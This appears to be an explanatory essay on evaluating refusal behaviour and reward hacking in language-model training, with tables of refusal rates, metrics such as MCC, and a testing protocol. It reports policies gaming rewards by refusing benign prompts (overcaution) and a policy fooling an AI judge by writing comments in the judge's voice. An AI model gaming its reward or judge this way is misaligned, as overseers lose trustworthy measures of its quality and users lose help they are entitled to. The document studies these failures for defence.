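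The choice of measure affects real results. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested its method, PreSafe, on 500 benign and 313 harmful prompts. The table shows the paper's results for Qwen3-8B, with balanced accuracy and MCC calculated from the refusal rates. The methods in the table train on example responses without a reward, so they matter here only for the choice of measure.

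| Training | Benign refused | Harmful refused | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 73.6% | 0.77 | 81% | 0.63 |
| SafeChain | 11.0% | 40.7% | 0.51 | 65% | 0.35 |
| R2D | 71.8% | 98.5% | 0.63 | 63% | 0.34 |
| PreSafe | 10.8% | 95.5% | 0.90 | 92% | 0.83 |
| Always refusing | 100% | 100% | 0.56 | 50% | 0 |

By F1, R2D looks clearly better than SafeChain, and SafeChain looks worse than refusing everything. By balanced accuracy and MCC, SafeChain and R2D are about equal. R2D refuses most benign prompts, while SafeChain fails to refuse most harmful ones, and a single score can't distinguish these failures. Papers should therefore report both error rates, even if they also include a summary score.

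### Pairing harmful and benign prompts

Refusal studies often pair harmful prompts with similarly worded benign ones, as XSTest does. One of XSTest's safe prompts asks how to kill a Python process, and Llama 2 refused on the grounds that it couldn't help harm a living being.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 21 open models, using XSTest and three other benchmarks. The table gives five models' results on OR-Bench, a larger set of prompts near the boundary. A response to a harmful prompt counts as an error only if it is unsafe.

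| Model | Benign prompts refused | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3 7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate barely predicts how often it complies with harmful requests. But with only 21 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to +0.41, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The models also come from different developers with different data and methods, so the correlation doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single training run. Fine-tuning on short refusals, for example, lowers one error rate and raises the other.

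The choice of benchmark changed some results greatly. Airavata refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's benign prompts but only 1.6% of XSTest's, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed the model's main fault.

Al Hasan and Biswas also used two language models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, to judge every response. Across the models tested, the two judges' estimates had a correlation of 0.99 for benign refusal but only 0.36 for unsafe compliance. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe compliance rate was 0.11% under the Llama judge and 1.12% under the Qwen judge. Their judgments differed mainly on responses that gave partial help or opened with a warning. A drop in unsafe compliance from 1% to 0.5% under one judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has become safer.

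One of the researchers checked 50 cases in which the judges disagreed and reports agreeing with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. These add up to 88, but the total could be at most 50 if the judges gave different labels in every case, so either the check used a looser definition of agreement or it contains a mistake.

### Proxy gains that are not real

Yao and colleagues compared the starting model's and the trained policy's responses to the same prompts, because average scores before and after training don't show which responses earned the extra reward. In their main experiments, Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters received an image and a question, and had to answer benign requests and refuse risky ones. Rules calculated the reward, so the policy was exploiting errors that the experimenters had built in.

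The simplest reward used only the prompt's label and whether the response contained a refusal phrase:

| Prompt | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

If a policy estimates that a prompt is risky with probability q and otherwise benign, refusing has the higher expected reward when q is above one third. A further penalty of 0.01 per word lowers this threshold to about 18% when a refusal is 10 words long and an answer is 150. Refusing always has the higher expected reward on ambiguous prompts. Yao and colleagues use the term Decision Hacking to describe a policy exploiting unequal rewards by refusing benign or ambiguous requests. A learned reward model can create the same incentive even if nobody chose it.

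They measured exploitation in four ways, using a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, as the judge:

- The Reward Hacking Rate is the share of the trained policy's responses that the judge classes as reward hacking.
- The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is the same share, counted only among prompts where the trained policy got a higher proxy reward than the starting model.
- The Reward-Oracle Gap is the average change in the judge's quality score, on a scale from 0 to 10.
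- The Worse Rate is the share of prompts on which the judge's score fell.

Suppose a policy hacks on 30 of 100 prompts. Its proxy reward rose on 40 of the 100, and it hacks on 18 of those 40. The Reward Hacking Rate is 30% and the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is 45%, so hacking is more common where the proxy reward rose than across all prompts. Yao and colleagues found this pattern in several settings and concluded that training was creating new failures.

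The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate doesn't quite establish that training caused the failures, because it requires the proxy reward to have risen but doesn't require the starting model's response to have been any better. The responses to all 18 prompts might already have been bad before training. Counting changes directly avoids this problem. In *Better Call Reward*, the answers to 141 of 320 held-out questions went from right to wrong after training and four went from wrong to right, which leaves little doubt that training caused the decline.

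The Worse Rate is useful because the average score can rise even when many responses get worse. Under the simple reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's quality score fell by 0.64 on average, and 54.9% of its responses got worse. A second reward also favoured words shared with a reference answer, and scored refusals of ambiguous prompts lower than answers to them. It raised the same model's average score by 0.22, but 26.4% of responses got worse. The 2-billion-parameter model had almost the same average gain, 0.21, but 40% of its responses got worse.

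Adding ambiguous prompts raised the smallest model's Reward Hacking Rate under the simple reward from 42.6% to 48.1%. Yao and colleagues added such prompts to both the training and the test data, so part of the increase may come from a harder test.

### Measuring the judge during training

When a policy starts to exploit a model that supplies its reward, that model's verdicts become less accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tracked this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. They used a rule to compare the answers with known ones, but only for evaluation, so the policy was exploiting the smaller model's judgement, much as it would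 exploit a learned reward model.

Kenton and colleagues treat the judge as a classifier of correct and incorrect solutions, calculate its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) throughout training, and define reward hacking as a fall in this MCC. They chose MCC over accuracy because it counts both kinds of mistake and depends less on the share of correct solutions, though it still depends on it somewhat. If a judge is right on 85% of correct and 85% of incorrect solutions, its MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.65 as the share of correct solutions rises from 50% to 75%. A small fall in MCC therefore doesn't prove exploitation, and the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect solutions would show what had changed.

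With the judge alone, reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the policy's accuracy fell. The policy learned to write comments in the judge's voice. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. In debate training, the same policy also played a critic, arguing against each solution before the judge voted and earning whatever reward the solver lost. The judge's MCC then stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

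| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. Debate's stability over the same number of steps is also hard to interpret. It used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit the judge. Slower training doesn't explain the higher peak, though. A plot against KL divergence would have helped to separate the effect of slower training from the effect of debate itself.

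The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors.

Kenton and colleagues also trained on a random 20% of the problems. Training reward rose faster, and accuracy on held-out problems was worse. Using less data opened a large gap between training and held-out reward when rewards came from known answers, but the gap grew much less when they came from the judge. Learning to fool the judge apparently carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because the same tricks work on any problem. A developer who sees similar rewards on training and held-out prompts therefore can't rule out that the policy is exploiting the reward.

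This finding also complicates tests of class balancing. Balancing a 90/10 dataset by removing examples can leave only a fifth of them, about the same reduction as in this experiment. If exploitation then increases, the smaller dataset could be the cause, and the increase could hide a benefit of balancing.

### Judges that share the reward model's biases

Most tasks have no known answers, so the gold measure is another model, the judge, which may make the same mistakes as the proxy. Suppose the proxy reward is quality plus polish, and the judge's score is quality plus half of the polish. If a policy loses 0.3 points of quality and gains 1 point of polish, its proxy reward rises by 0.7 and the judge's score rises by 0.2, even though quality has fallen.

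Gao and colleagues recognized this limitation in their own design, where all the reward models came from the same family. They warned that correlations between the models might keep the results from carrying over to human judges. Their gold model also couldn't reveal cases where human labels differ from what people want. Yao and colleagues used Qwen models for both the policies and the judge, and a different Qwen model to write the judge's reference answers. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* likens shared pretraining to the revolving door between regulators and the firms they regulate.

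Using a judge from another developer helps only if it has different biases. Models from different developers often learn from similar text and preference data, so models that agree may still share biases. Developers can test a judge for known biases with the kind of rewritten pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues used on reward models. To find biases nobody has thought of, they need people to read the trained policy's responses.

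The judge should also have had no part in the intervention. In the tests of Dynalize, however, the main judge had written the penalties.

### A minimal protocol

The following tests would be enough to support a claim that an intervention prevents exploitation at an acceptable cost:

1. Train an unmodified baseline from the same starting model, and tune its KL penalty as carefully as the new method's. If the baseline never exploits its reward, the experiment can't show that the intervention prevents exploitation.
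2. Test each intervention separately. For reward shaping combined with class balancing, this takes four versions: neither, shaping only, balancing only, and both. If balancing discards data, add a version trained on a random subset of the same size.
3. Continue training well past the point where the baseline's quality peaks. Save checkpoints throughout, and compare gold reward at equal divergence as well as at the peak and the end. For shaped rewards, record the unshaped score too.
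4. Report the error rate on each class, using benign prompts that resemble harmful ones as well as ordinary ones. For persuasion training, the two rates would be how often the policy abandons a correct answer and how often it keeps a wrong one. Include the scores of a policy that always does the same thing.
5. Use a judge that played no part in training, data selection or the choice of checkpoints. Have people check a sample of responses from every version, including the baseline.
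6. Measure general abilities with known answers, such as mathematics and factual questions, and count how many answers changed in each direction. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so comparing two averages could easily miss a loss of one point.
7. Repeat every version with several random seeds and report each run. If one run in five collapses, three seeds will miss the problem about half the time, and ten seeds will miss it 11% of the time.

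Training four versions with three seeds each takes 12 runs, before any tuning of the penalty. Developers with less compute can use a smaller model or test one intervention at a time, but they should not shorten the runs, because some differences appear late. PAR and min-max scaling, for example, looked similar until the second epoch. Developers should also decide before training how large a loss of ability they would accept, and how many refusals of harmless requests for each harmful answer prevented.
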